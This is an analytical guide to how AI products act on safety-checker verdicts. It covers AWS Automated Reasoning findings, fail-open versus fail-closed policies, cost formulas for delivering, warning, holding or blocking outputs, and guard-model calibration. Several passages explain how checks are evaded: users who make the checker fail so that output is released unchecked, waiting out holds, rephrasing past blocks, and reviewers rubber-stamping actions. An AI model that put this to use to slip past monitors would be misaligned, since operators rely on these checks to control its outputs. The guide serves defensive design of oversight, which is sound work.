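A company uploads a document such as its employee handbook, and the software turns it into logical rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes how the software then checks a chatbot's answer in two steps. First, several language models translate the conversation into premises (the facts of the case) and claims (what the answer asserts). Then a solver, a program that does formal logic, tests the claims against the rules. For example, if an employee says they work full-time and have been there for 18 months, and the chatbot tells them they are eligible for parental leave, the premises are "full-time" and "18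 months" and the claim is "eligible". Under a rule that full-time employees with more than 12 months of service are eligible, the claim is valid.

The examples below come from AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*, and AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* recommends most of the responses.

| Finding | Example | What the application should do |
|---|---|---|
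| Valid | The policy grants leave after a year, and the answer says that 18 months is enough | Serve the answer and log the proof |
| Invalid | Under the same policy, the answer says that three months is enough | Rewrite it, and block it if rewriting keeps failing |
| Satisfiable | The policy also requires form HR-101, which the answer doesn't mention | Add the missing condition or ask the user about it |
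| Impossible | The user asks about benefits for people who work "negative hours", or the policy contradicts itself | Ask the user to clarify, then look for a fault in the policy |
| Translation ambiguous | "Can they take leave?", with no sign of who "they" are | Ask the user |
| Too complex | One answer makes hundreds of connected claims about benefits | Split it up, or say that the answer couldn't be verified |
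| No translations | The user asks an HR chatbot about the weather | Serve the answer unvalidated, or use a different check |

These checks never block anything, so the application must handle every finding. If it blocks "invalid" and serves everything else, it will deliver answers that the check couldn't assess. Blocking everything except "valid" would be just as crude, because the application can often resolve an ambiguity by asking the user a single question.

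A "valid" finding also covers less than it may seem to. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the check might return "valid". The finding will probably list the fake note as untranslated, but the application has to inspect that list to catch it. The mathematical proof also starts from a translation by language models, which can be wrong.

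An "invalid" finding depends on how the rules are written. The sample 12-month rule defines who is eligible but doesn't make everyone else ineligible. By itself, it can't contradict an answer that grants leave after three months, so the finding would be "satisfiable". To produce an "invalid" finding, the policy needs another rule that excludes people with too little service.

Companies can choose how often the check returns no verdict by setting a confidence threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer wrong verdicts but more missing ones. The confidence score is the share of translating models that agree on a meaning. If four out of five agreed, the score would be 0.8, so the translation would pass a threshold of 0.5 but be marked ambiguous at 0.9.

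One answer can produce several findings, and AWS suggests using the worst as the overall result. It ranks "ambiguous" as worse than "invalid", so if an answer contains one vague claim and one false one, a program that reads only the overall result will ask the user a question and may miss the false claim. AWS's sample function also returns nothing when there are no findings, which can happen if a setup mistake makes Bedrock skip the check. The program should treat an empty result as "not checked".

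When an answer fails, AWS recommends a loop of two to five rewrites, with a new check after each. If none passes, it suggests returning the best attempt with a warning or sending a fallback message. A warning may be enough if the answer is merely incomplete, but the fallback is safer if the answer still contradicts the policy, because the company knows it is wrong.

#### When a check decides too much

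A firm may have to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can count the days, but somebody has to judge whether a conflict is material. If the system leaves both checks to code, it may approve any disclosure that mentions a conflict, even though nobody has judged whether the conflict is material.

Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested whether language models can tell conditions that code can settle from those that need judgement. Four models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases but often disagreed about conditions taken from regulations. On an AI agent's own rules, they wrongly said that code could settle 29% to 71% of the conditions that needed judgement. A newer reasoning model did so for 92%. These percentages are rough, because there were only 24 such conditions and a language model had supplied most of the reference answers, but they still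 give a company good reason to have a person decide in advance which rules code can settle.

### Fail open or fail closed

When no verdict arrives, the simplest rules are to deliver the output (fail open) or withhold it (fail closed). Suppose a product generates 1,000,000 outputs a month, 0.1% of them are harmful, and the check returns no verdict on 0.5%. That leaves 5,000 unverified outputs. If missing verdicts are unrelated to harm, failing open delivers about 5 harmful outputs a month, and failing closed withholds about 4,995 harmless ones.

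On these numbers, failing open looks sensible for most products. The hypothetical checker already misses 100 harmful outputs when it works, so missing 5 more makes little difference. Failing closed is worthwhile only if one harmful output does more damage than withholding 999 harmless ones, which could be true of bank transfers but probably not of recipes.

But the calculation depends on failures being independent of harm. If some people who seek harmful outputs can make the check fail, the result changes quickly:

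| Share of harmful outputs whose requester can make the check fail | Harmful outputs released by failing open | Harmless outputs withheld by failing closed, per harmful one stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 999 |
| 10% | about 105 | about 48 |
| All | 1,000 | about 5 |

The operator might not notice. In the middle row, the number of harmful outputs released by failing open rises twentyfold, but the overall failure rate rises only from 0.50% to 0.51%.

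Even without an attacker, checks can fail more often on harmful outputs than on harmless ones. If each claim in an answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, an answer with 5 claims contains an error about 5% of the time, and one with 200 claims about 87% of the time. The longer answer is also much more likely to be too complex to check, so failing open would release many of the answers that most need checking.

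A company can test for this by checking the unverified outputs once the checker recovers. With 90% detection and a 1% false positive rate, the hypothetical checker should flag about 54 of the 5,000, and reviewers should find 4 or 5 of those flags correct. If they find 45 correct flags instead, harm is about ten times as common among failed checks as elsewhere, and the company should reconsider failing open.

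Failures also tend to cluster. A failure rate of 0.5% over a 30-day month could mean a single outage of 3.6 hours. During that outage, failing closed would shut down the whole product, while failing open would leave it unprotected and let anyone who noticed send all their harmful requests.

### How attackers got past certificate checks

Web browsers had a problem with late or missing verdicts for years. A website proves its identity with a certificate, which its issuer can revoke early, for instance because someone may have stolen the site's secret key. While connecting to a site, browsers used to check with the issuer whether the certificate had been revoked, often through a system called OCSP, and they accepted the certificate if no reply came.

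*Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post on the ImperialViolet blog by Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, explains why this gave so little protection. To use a stolen certificate, an attacker normally has to intercept the victim's connection to the website, and from that position can usually block the browser's query to the issuer as well. The check then fails, and the browser accepts the revoked certificate. Langley compared such checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash" because they worked nearly all the time, but an attacker could disable them when they were needed.

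Browser makers had good reasons to fail open. Hotel networks often block outside connections until a guest logs in, so a browser that failed closed might have refused to show the login page. Langley's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) adds that if every browser had failed closed, an attacker who knocked out an issuer's servers could have taken down many websites.

Chrome responded by stopping live checks in most cases and sending browsers a list of important revocations in advance. An attacker who wanted to hide a revocation from a user then had to block updates continuously from the time the issuer revoked the certificate. Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* likewise notes that any revocation list a browser downloaded earlier on a safe network still works when an attacker blocks live checks, provided the revocation was already on it.

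Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) says Chrome's list covered only about 35,000 of 4 million revocations, or 1%. Since version 137, desktop Firefox has kept a compressed list that Mozilla says covers all revocations in the public certificate logs. It updates every 12 hours and uses about 300 kilobytes a day. Mozilla planned to drop live OCSP checks for the most basic type of certificate in version 142. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* states the aim of failing closed as far as possible, which is much easier when the browser can check revocations on the user's own computer.

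The rest of the industry has also moved away from live checks. Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP* reports that browser makers and certificate issuers voted in August 2023 to make OCSP optional, require revocation lists and allow short-lived certificates. Let's Encrypt, a large issuer, turned off its OCSP service on August 6, 2025 (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*). A six-day certificate needs revocation much less because it soon expires unless the issuer renews it. A company could treat an AI agent's permissions the same way, ending access after an hour unless a successful check extends it.

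The comparison with AI checkers has limits. A browser can download a list of bad certificates, but nobody can list every harmful answer in advance. Someone attacking an AI checker usually controls the text, not the network, so running the checker on the company's own servers won't stop them from sending something too long or too strange to check. Langley thought fail-open checks still made sense in one case, signed programs that arrive by email, because an attacker who can send an email often can't block the check. Similarly, failing open is easier to defend for a random server fault than for a failure that the user can cause.

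### Between delivering and withholding

Companies can often avoid choosing between the two. The easiest option is to retry the check. If each attempt fails independently 0.5% of the time, one retry reduces the unverified outputs from 5,000 to 25. Retrying won't help if the text is too long for the checker, and during an outage it adds traffic to a service that is already failing. A program should therefore retry after a timeout but not after a finding such as "too complex".

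A second checker can take over when the first fails, as long as it fails for different reasons. A backup in the same data centre may go down along with the first. The backup can be less accurate than the first checker and still be useful. Suppose it catches 60% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If the first checker's failures are unrelated to whether an output is harmful, using the backup on the 5,000 unverified outputs would release 2 harmful outputs and withhold about 100 harmless ones. Releasing all 5,000 would let through 5 harmful outputs, while withholding them all would block 4,995 harmless ones.

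The application can also send a restricted reply. Someone in distress could get a crisis number and a short message, which need no new check because a person wrote and approved them beforehand. An agent could keep using tools that only read information and postpone changes until the checker is working again. If the outage continues, the agent could hand control to the user, as Claude Code does after repeated refusals.

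The last option is a hold with a deadline, and the company must decide in advance what happens when the time runs out. AWS's sample chatbot asks the user to clarify a doubtful answer and resumes automatically if they don't reply. That is reasonable when another check follows, but a held payment shouldn't go through because nobody responded. An attacker can get past a hold that ends in delivery just by waiting. Cancelling at the deadline avoids this, but the company may lose something urgent, so it should tell the user early enough for them to make other arrangements.

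A company that holds outputs for review also needs enough reviewers for its busiest hour. Reviewing 5,000 outputs at a minute each takes about 83 hours, which a small team could manage over a month. If all 5,000 arrived during one 3.6-hour outage, the company would need about 23 people reviewing without a break to keep up.

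## How to choose a delivery policy

A delivery policy can go wrong by letting a harmful output take effect or by withholding a harmless one. The best response to a flagged output depends on how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do. A company can estimate both, at least roughly, and compare its options on one scale.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | The chance that the flagged output is harmful |
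| L | The loss if a harmful output takes effect |
| C | The cost of losing a harmless output |
| r | The heeding rate, or share of correct warnings that people act on |
| s | The share of harmless outputs that people wrongly reject after a warning |
| w | The cost of the warning itself, such as the time people spend reading it |

The costs don't have to be in money. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, also counts wasted time and the severity of an illness, but warns that people often measure costs from different baselines. Here C is the benefit a user misses by not getting a harmless answer. A company that also counted this benefit as a gain when it delivered the answer would be counting it twice.

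The expected cost of each response to a flagged output is:

- Deliver: pL
- Warn: p(1 − r)L + (1 − p)sC + w
- Block: (1 − p)C

The losses from using warnings include both the harm to people who ignore correct ones and the value people lose by obeying false ones.

Blocking does less expected damage than delivering when (1 − p)C is less than pL, or equivalently when p is greater than C/(C + L). If a harmful output does ten times as much damage as losing a harmless one, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. It can therefore make sense to block an output that is probably harmless. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

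### When a warning is the cheapest option

A warning has the lowest expected loss of the three responses when p is between two thresholds. It is better than delivering when p is above (sC + w)/(rL + sC), and better than blocking when p is below ((1 − s)C − w)/((1 − r)L + (1 − s)C).

The table gives the range for several losses and two heeding rates in an invented case where C = 10, s = 0.03 and w = 0.1.

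| L | Block rather than deliver above | Warning cheapest if r = 0.15 | Warning cheapest if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 22% to 53% | 4.8% to 82% |
| 100 | 9.1% | 2.6% to 10.1% | 0.5% to 32% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.27% to 1.1% | 0.05% to 4.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.10% | 0.03% to 0.11% | 0.005% to 0.48% |

With L = 100 and a heeding rate of 15%, a warning is the best choice only in a narrow range of p. The hypothetical checker in the first section falls inside that range, since about 8.3% of its flags are correct. Its expected loss per flagged output is 8.3 for delivering, 9.2 for blocking and 7.4 for warning, so a warning reduces the loss from delivering by only about a tenth. If people heeded 80% of correct warnings, the expected loss with a warning would fall to 2.0. The heeding rate therefore matters most, and a company that hasn't measured it can't tell how much a warning would help.

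A warning also has to change behaviour more when it is right than when it is wrong. For a warning to be the best option at some value of p, r must be greater than s + w(C + L)/(CL), which is 4.1% when L = 100. If people reject harmless outputs as often as harmful ones, the warning amounts to blocking some outputs at random. Some real warnings come fairly close to this. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, highlighting doubtful words cut people's use of wrong advice by about a third, but also cut their use of right advice by about a fifth. With those rates for r and s, and L = 100, the range of p in which a warning is best shrinks to between 6.5% and 10.3%.

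The choice depends heavily on L. With p at 8.3% and r at 0.15, the company should deliver if L is 10, warn if it is 100 and block if it is 1,000. One checker often covers harms as different as insults and bomb-making, so a single delivery policy for all its flags will be wrong for many of them.

### Adding a hold

A hold brings in the reviewer's mistakes, the delay and the labour. Let a be the share of harmful outputs that reviewers approve, b the share of harmless ones that they reject, d the cost of delaying a harmless output, and h the cost of the reviewer's time. Then:

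- Hold: paL + (1 − p)(bC + d) + h

Suppose d = 0.5 and h = 1. The reviewers in the table have the error rates measured in the two permission experiments described earlier. For Anthropic's testers, b is unknown, so the table uses 3%, the rate at which people reject Claude Code's prompts in ordinary use.

| Response, with p = 8.3% and L = 100 | Cost per flagged output |
|---|---|
| Warn, r = 0.8 | 2.0 |
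| Hold, reviewers like Yan's | 5.3 |
| Warn, r = 0.15 | 7.4 |
| Deliver | 8.3 |
| Hold, reviewers like Anthropic's testers | 8.9 |
| Block | 9.2 |

A hold with inattentive reviewers costs more than delivering everything, because it adds labour and delay but gives little protection. When the loss L is large enough, blocking costs less than a hold even with good reviewers. If L is 1,000, blocking still costs 9.2 per flagged output, but a hold with reviewers like Yan's costs 35 because they approve about 40% of harmful outputs.

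Holding is an old idea in statistics. Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), describes when a classifier should decline to decide. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule for two classes. If either kind of error has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of c, the classifier should decline whenever the probability of the positive class is between c and 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it should decide only if it is at least 80% sure.

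With unequal losses, and a fixed loss H for a hold that always ends in the right decision, the same reasoning leads to holding when p is between H/L and 1 − H/C. Chow's rule is the special case in which L and C are both 1. The range is much narrower when reviewers make mistakes. In the invented example, a hold has a lower expected loss than delivering or blocking for any p from about 1.5% to 89% with perfect reviewers, but only from 3.4% to 16% with reviewers like Yan's.

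Some guards for AI agents use the same three-way split. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) trains a model on labelled examples to execute each proposed action, ask a person about it or refuse it. The labels implicitly reflect how serious each kind of mistake is, so a company where mistakes have different consequences may need different labels. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) treats the thresholds between passing, steering and blocking as choices for each organisation.

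### A checker's score is not p

Using these formulas requires a probability, and a score of 0.9 from a checker seldom means a 90% chance of harm, partly because of the base rate. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) convert their guard model's score into a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. Elkan proves a formula for correcting such a figure when only the base rate differs. A probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If only one output in 1,000 is harmful, we divide those odds by 999, and the probability falls to about 0.9%. In the invented example with L = 100 and a heeding rate of 15%, the company should then deliver the output without a warning. If people heeded 80% of correct warnings, a warning would still be slightly better.

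Checkers also tend to be overconfident. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between how confident the checker was and how often it was right. If a checker is 95% confident in a group of verdicts and 80% of them are right, the gap is 15 points. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on twelve benchmarks. The lowest average errors were 14.4 points for users' prompts and 11.4 for models' responses. On prompts designed to evade safeguards, one guard classified very accurately but had an error of 34.9 points. Newer guards aren't necessarily much better. Lek and colleagues report 13.8 points for Qwen3Guard and 8.8 for their own model. Even an error of 8.8 points is wider than the whole range in which the weaker warning is worth using.

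*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is also no longer optimal when the probabilities contain these errors, and proposes separate thresholds for each class.

A practical solution is to choose the cut-off that gives the lowest average penalty on real examples, without assuming that the score is an accurate probability. Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, did this for a helpdesk program that either sent a ticket to a department or left it to a person. The penalty was 0 for a correct decision, 1 for human sorting and 5 for a wrong department, so the program should act when it has at least an 80% chance of being right. For one simple classifier, however, the best cut-off on the calibration data was a score of 0.60, probably because its scores were lower than its actual accuracy. Gupta then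 tested that cut-off once on separate tickets. It reduced the average penalty from 0.763 to 0.472 and wrong decisions from 15.3% to 3.5%.

Recalibration can't add information to a confidence score that has none. When Gupta gave GPT-4o mini a few examples, it reported complete confidence on every ticket but was right only 46% of the time. Recalibrating lowered every score to 0.48, which was close to the model's actual accuracy but still didn't separate good decisions from bad ones.

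Some developers set thresholds without considering how bad each kind of error is. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes one method that maximises the detection rate plus the share of harmless cases that pass. This gives equal weight to missing 1% of harmful outputs and flagging 1% of harmless ones. If one output in 1,000 is harmful, this amounts to treating a missed harmful output as 999 times as bad as a flagged harmless one. That ratio may be right for some harms, but nobody has decided that it is. Another method in the same paper sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example. The checker then catches all of those examples, but a single unusual one can determine the threshold for all outputs.

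### Warnings that wear out

The formula treats the heeding rate as fixed, but it falls when people see too many false warnings. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) builds this effect into a model of weather warnings and illustrates the problem with Aesop's fable. Responding costs six villagers an hour's work each, worth $60 in total, while a wolf that kills three sheep costs them $600. The boy should therefore call them whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even if up to 90% of his calls are false, but the villagers in the story stop coming long before that.

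In the simplest version of the model, all forecast probabilities are equally common, acting on a warning costs almost nothing, and the fraction of warnings people heed equals the warning threshold, t. For example, if forecasters warn only when they are at least 60% sure, people heed 60% of warnings. Warnings then cover a share 1 − t² of all losses, and people heed a fraction t of them, so the share of losses prevented is t(1 − t²). This share is greatest when t is 1/√3, about 58%. If people always heeded warnings, the best threshold would be close to zero.

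Fewer warnings can therefore prevent more harm, but this is of limited use for AI checkers. Roulston and Smith found that raising the threshold saves less than 5% when confident forecasts are rare and people are intolerant of false alarms. The hypothetical checker, with eleven false flags for every correct one, is probably in this position. A stricter warning threshold would help it little, so it needs better precision or a different response.

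The model's relationship between false alarms and heeding is an assumption. People may be more forgiving than this implies. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note on disaster warnings, says that one false alarm usually doesn't weaken the response to the next if people understand why it happened. But people do respond less over time to hazards with a high share of false alarms. An AI company could tell users when it finds that a warning was wrong, and explain why.

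Roulston and Smith would rather give people the probability and let them decide, since each person's costs differ. Bolton and Katok (2018) report in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game* that earlier studies found probabilities can improve decisions, but by less than they could in theory. Chatbot users may benefit even less, because they interpret confidence figures differently from one another.

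### Harm to other people, and users who want it

Warnings don't protect victims who never see them, as in the earlier scam example. A company should still count all of L when it falls on somebody else. It may be tempted not to, because the user who complains about a blocked answer is a customer and the victim usually isn't.

Warnings also don't deter users who want the harmful output. With r = 0, the expected loss from warning is pL + (1 − p)sC + w, which is always more than the expected loss from delivering, so the company should deliver or block instead. A hold can still work, but only if someone other than the user decides.

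In many flagged categories, some users want the harmful output and others don't. If 90% of the harmful outputs in a category go to people who want them and ignore warnings, and the other users heed 80% of correct warnings, the overall heeding rate is 8%. For L = 100, the range in which a warning is best then shrinks from 0.5–32% to 4.8–9.4%. An average heeding rate from a test on cooperative volunteers would not show any of this.

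A determined user can also get around a block by rephrasing the request or using another product. If half of the blocked users get the same result anyway, blocking prevents only half of L, and the threshold for blocking rises from 9.1% to 16.7%. This is an argument against blocking information that anyone can find with a search engine. The argument is much weaker when finding the information elsewhere takes expertise or time that the user may lack.

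### Actions that nobody can undo

Expected cost is a sensible guide for decisions that a company makes thousands of times, because good and bad results average out, but it is a poor guide when a single loss could be one that the company or a victim couldn't recover from. For such harms, it is reasonable to set L well above the best estimate, or to cap the acceptable chance of harm and choose the policy with the lowest expected cost that stays below the cap.

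Timing also matters. *MobileGrail* (2026), a guard for agents that operate mobile phones, separates whether an action is unsafe from when to intervene. Opening a message and filling in the recipient aren't violations in themselves. The guard may block as soon as it can predict a violation, but no later than the step that commits it. Waiting gives it more evidence and does no harm as long as each earlier step can be undone. However, a small model may fail to predict whether pressing "Send" sends a message or opens a confirmation screen, so the last safe point to block can be hard to recognise.

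Stopping for review at every action that makes a commitment would overwhelm reviewers. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a test of when agents should ask for help, instructs the models it tests to involve a person only if such an action is materially risky, for instance because it is destructive, costly or hard to reverse.

The easiest improvement is often to make the action reversible. A backup lowers L for a deletion without any change to the checker, but it has to cover everything the action affects. *MAS-Guard* can check the messages an outside company's agent sends and receives, but it can't undo what that agent has already done internally.

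### Four cases

The numbers in these cases are invented, but the differences between the cases are real.

#### A doubtful citation

When a legal drafting tool can't find a case its model cited, a specific warning beside the citation is a good choice, because the lawyer wants to avoid an invented citation and can check it in minutes. If L = 100, r = 0.8 and one in five of these flags is correct, the expected loss is 4.3 for warning and 8 for removing the citation.

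The strongest objection is that lawyers have filed invented cases despite having every reason to check, harming their clients and the court. At r = 0.15, the loss from warning is 17, more than twice the loss from removing the citation. To address this, the tool can let the lawyer keep working but block export until they have confirmed or deleted each flagged citation. This is still a hold, and lawyers may learn to click through it, so the company should count how many invented citations remain in exported documents.

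#### A self-harm conversation

OpenAI has separate moderation categories for statements of intent to self-harm and for text that encourages self-harm or explains how to do it. When a user expresses intent, the product should respond supportively and offer a crisis line. If the model's answer contains instructions, the product should replace it with a safer reply and let the conversation continue.

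Blocking without a replacement is a bad choice here because it may leave a person in danger with nobody to talk to. The formula assumes that correctly blocking a harmful output does no harm. If leaving the person without help does as much damage as the answer would have done, blocking is not worthwhile at any value of p.

Supportive replies can continue for months while the danger grows, as the Raine family's complaint alleges. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes adding up risk over a conversation and responding in stages, starting with a warning and a question about the user's intent, then adding friction, then switching to a more cautious model, and finally ending the session. The early stages make sense here, but ending the session would cut off the person most at risk, so a human reviewer should take over at that point instead. The product also can't rely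 entirely on the checker. OpenAI's model scored 0.673 out of 1 on self-harm instructions and 0.826 on self-harm intent, so it is weaker on the category where a miss lets harmful advice reach the user.

#### Weapons-related content

There are three reasons to block detailed help with a biological weapon without offering the user a way to continue: the victims are other people, the user wants the answer, and nobody can undo the harm. If L is 1,000,000 and C is 10, blocking has a lower expected loss than delivering whenever p is above 0.001%.

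L should be the harm that this answer adds, not the damage that a weapon could do. Using the weapon's full damage leads to the strongest objection to the formula, which is that a large enough L would justify blocking most of chemistry. If only one harmful answer in 10,000 changes what an attacker can achieve, L falls to 100 and the threshold returns to 9.1%. Nobody knows the right figure to within a factor of ten, or probably even a hundred.

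Blocking is still the better choice for answers that give real, specific help, since wrongly delivering one could be catastrophic. The uncertainty is a good reason to keep the blocked category narrow. A provider should also give chemists and biologists with a legitimate need a way to apply for access.

#### A destructive agent command

Suppose a coding agent proposes to delete a database. A false positive may only force a retry, so if C is 1 and L is 1,000, the gate should block whenever p is above 0.1%. If a tested backup reduces L to 10, the threshold rises to 9.1%, and the agent can run many more commands without interruption.

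*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a suitable sequence. The guard passes the command, blocks it or tells the agent what to correct. If the agent uses up its retries without fixing the problem, the guard blocks the command permanently and sends a person an alert with the full history of the attempts.

The best argument against this is that the person may approve anything, as most of Anthropic's testers did. Sending only the unresolved cases helps, because there are few of them and each comes with an explanation. The alert should also say what the command would destroy, and the command should stay blocked if nobody answers. An overnight job may then sit idle until morning, which makes C more than a retry, but losing a night's work is usually much less serious than losing a database.

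### Moving from shadow mode to enforcement

Before turning on a gate, a company should measure the following on its own traffic:

- Precision in each score band, which gives p directly.
- The detection rate, on known harmful examples.
- What users lose when the checker is wrong, with separate figures for groups whose legitimate work resembles the harm.
- r and s, if a warning is an option. The company can show the warning to a random half of users and compare what they do, using only outputs for which a mistake would do little damage.
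- Reviewers' error rates and waiting times, if a hold is an option.
- How often verdicts arrive late or not at all, so that it can decide whether to fail closed.

The estimates don't have to be very precise. If reviewers find 41 correct flags among 500, the true precision is probably between 6% and 11%, so p could be above or below the 9.1% threshold. But near a threshold the two options cost nearly the same, so choosing the wrong one does little damage. An error in L is more serious. Gupta repeated the helpdesk analysis with 16 combinations of costs. In 14 of them, the chosen policy did better than both sending every ticket automatically and leaving every ticket to a person. A company can run a similar check by repeating its analysis with L ten times larger and ten times smaller. If the best response stays the same, the company doesn't need a more precise estimate of L.

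Enforcement can begin with the score bands where precision is clearly above the threshold, while the rest stay in shadow mode. Once the gate is on, the company no longer sees what blocked outputs would have done, so reviewers should keep reading a random sample of them, along with some outputs that the checker passed.

A company should revisit the policy whenever the checker or the underlying model changes, and when complaints rise or people start to ignore warnings. A change in the base rate is easier to overlook. If harmful outputs in the hypothetical product doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, the number of flags would rise by only about 8%, but precision would rise from 8.3% to 15.3%. At a heeding rate of 15%, that is enough to make blocking a better choice than warning. New model abilities can also make blocking the better choice, even if the scores stay the same, because a wrong answer does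 more harm once an agent can act on it.
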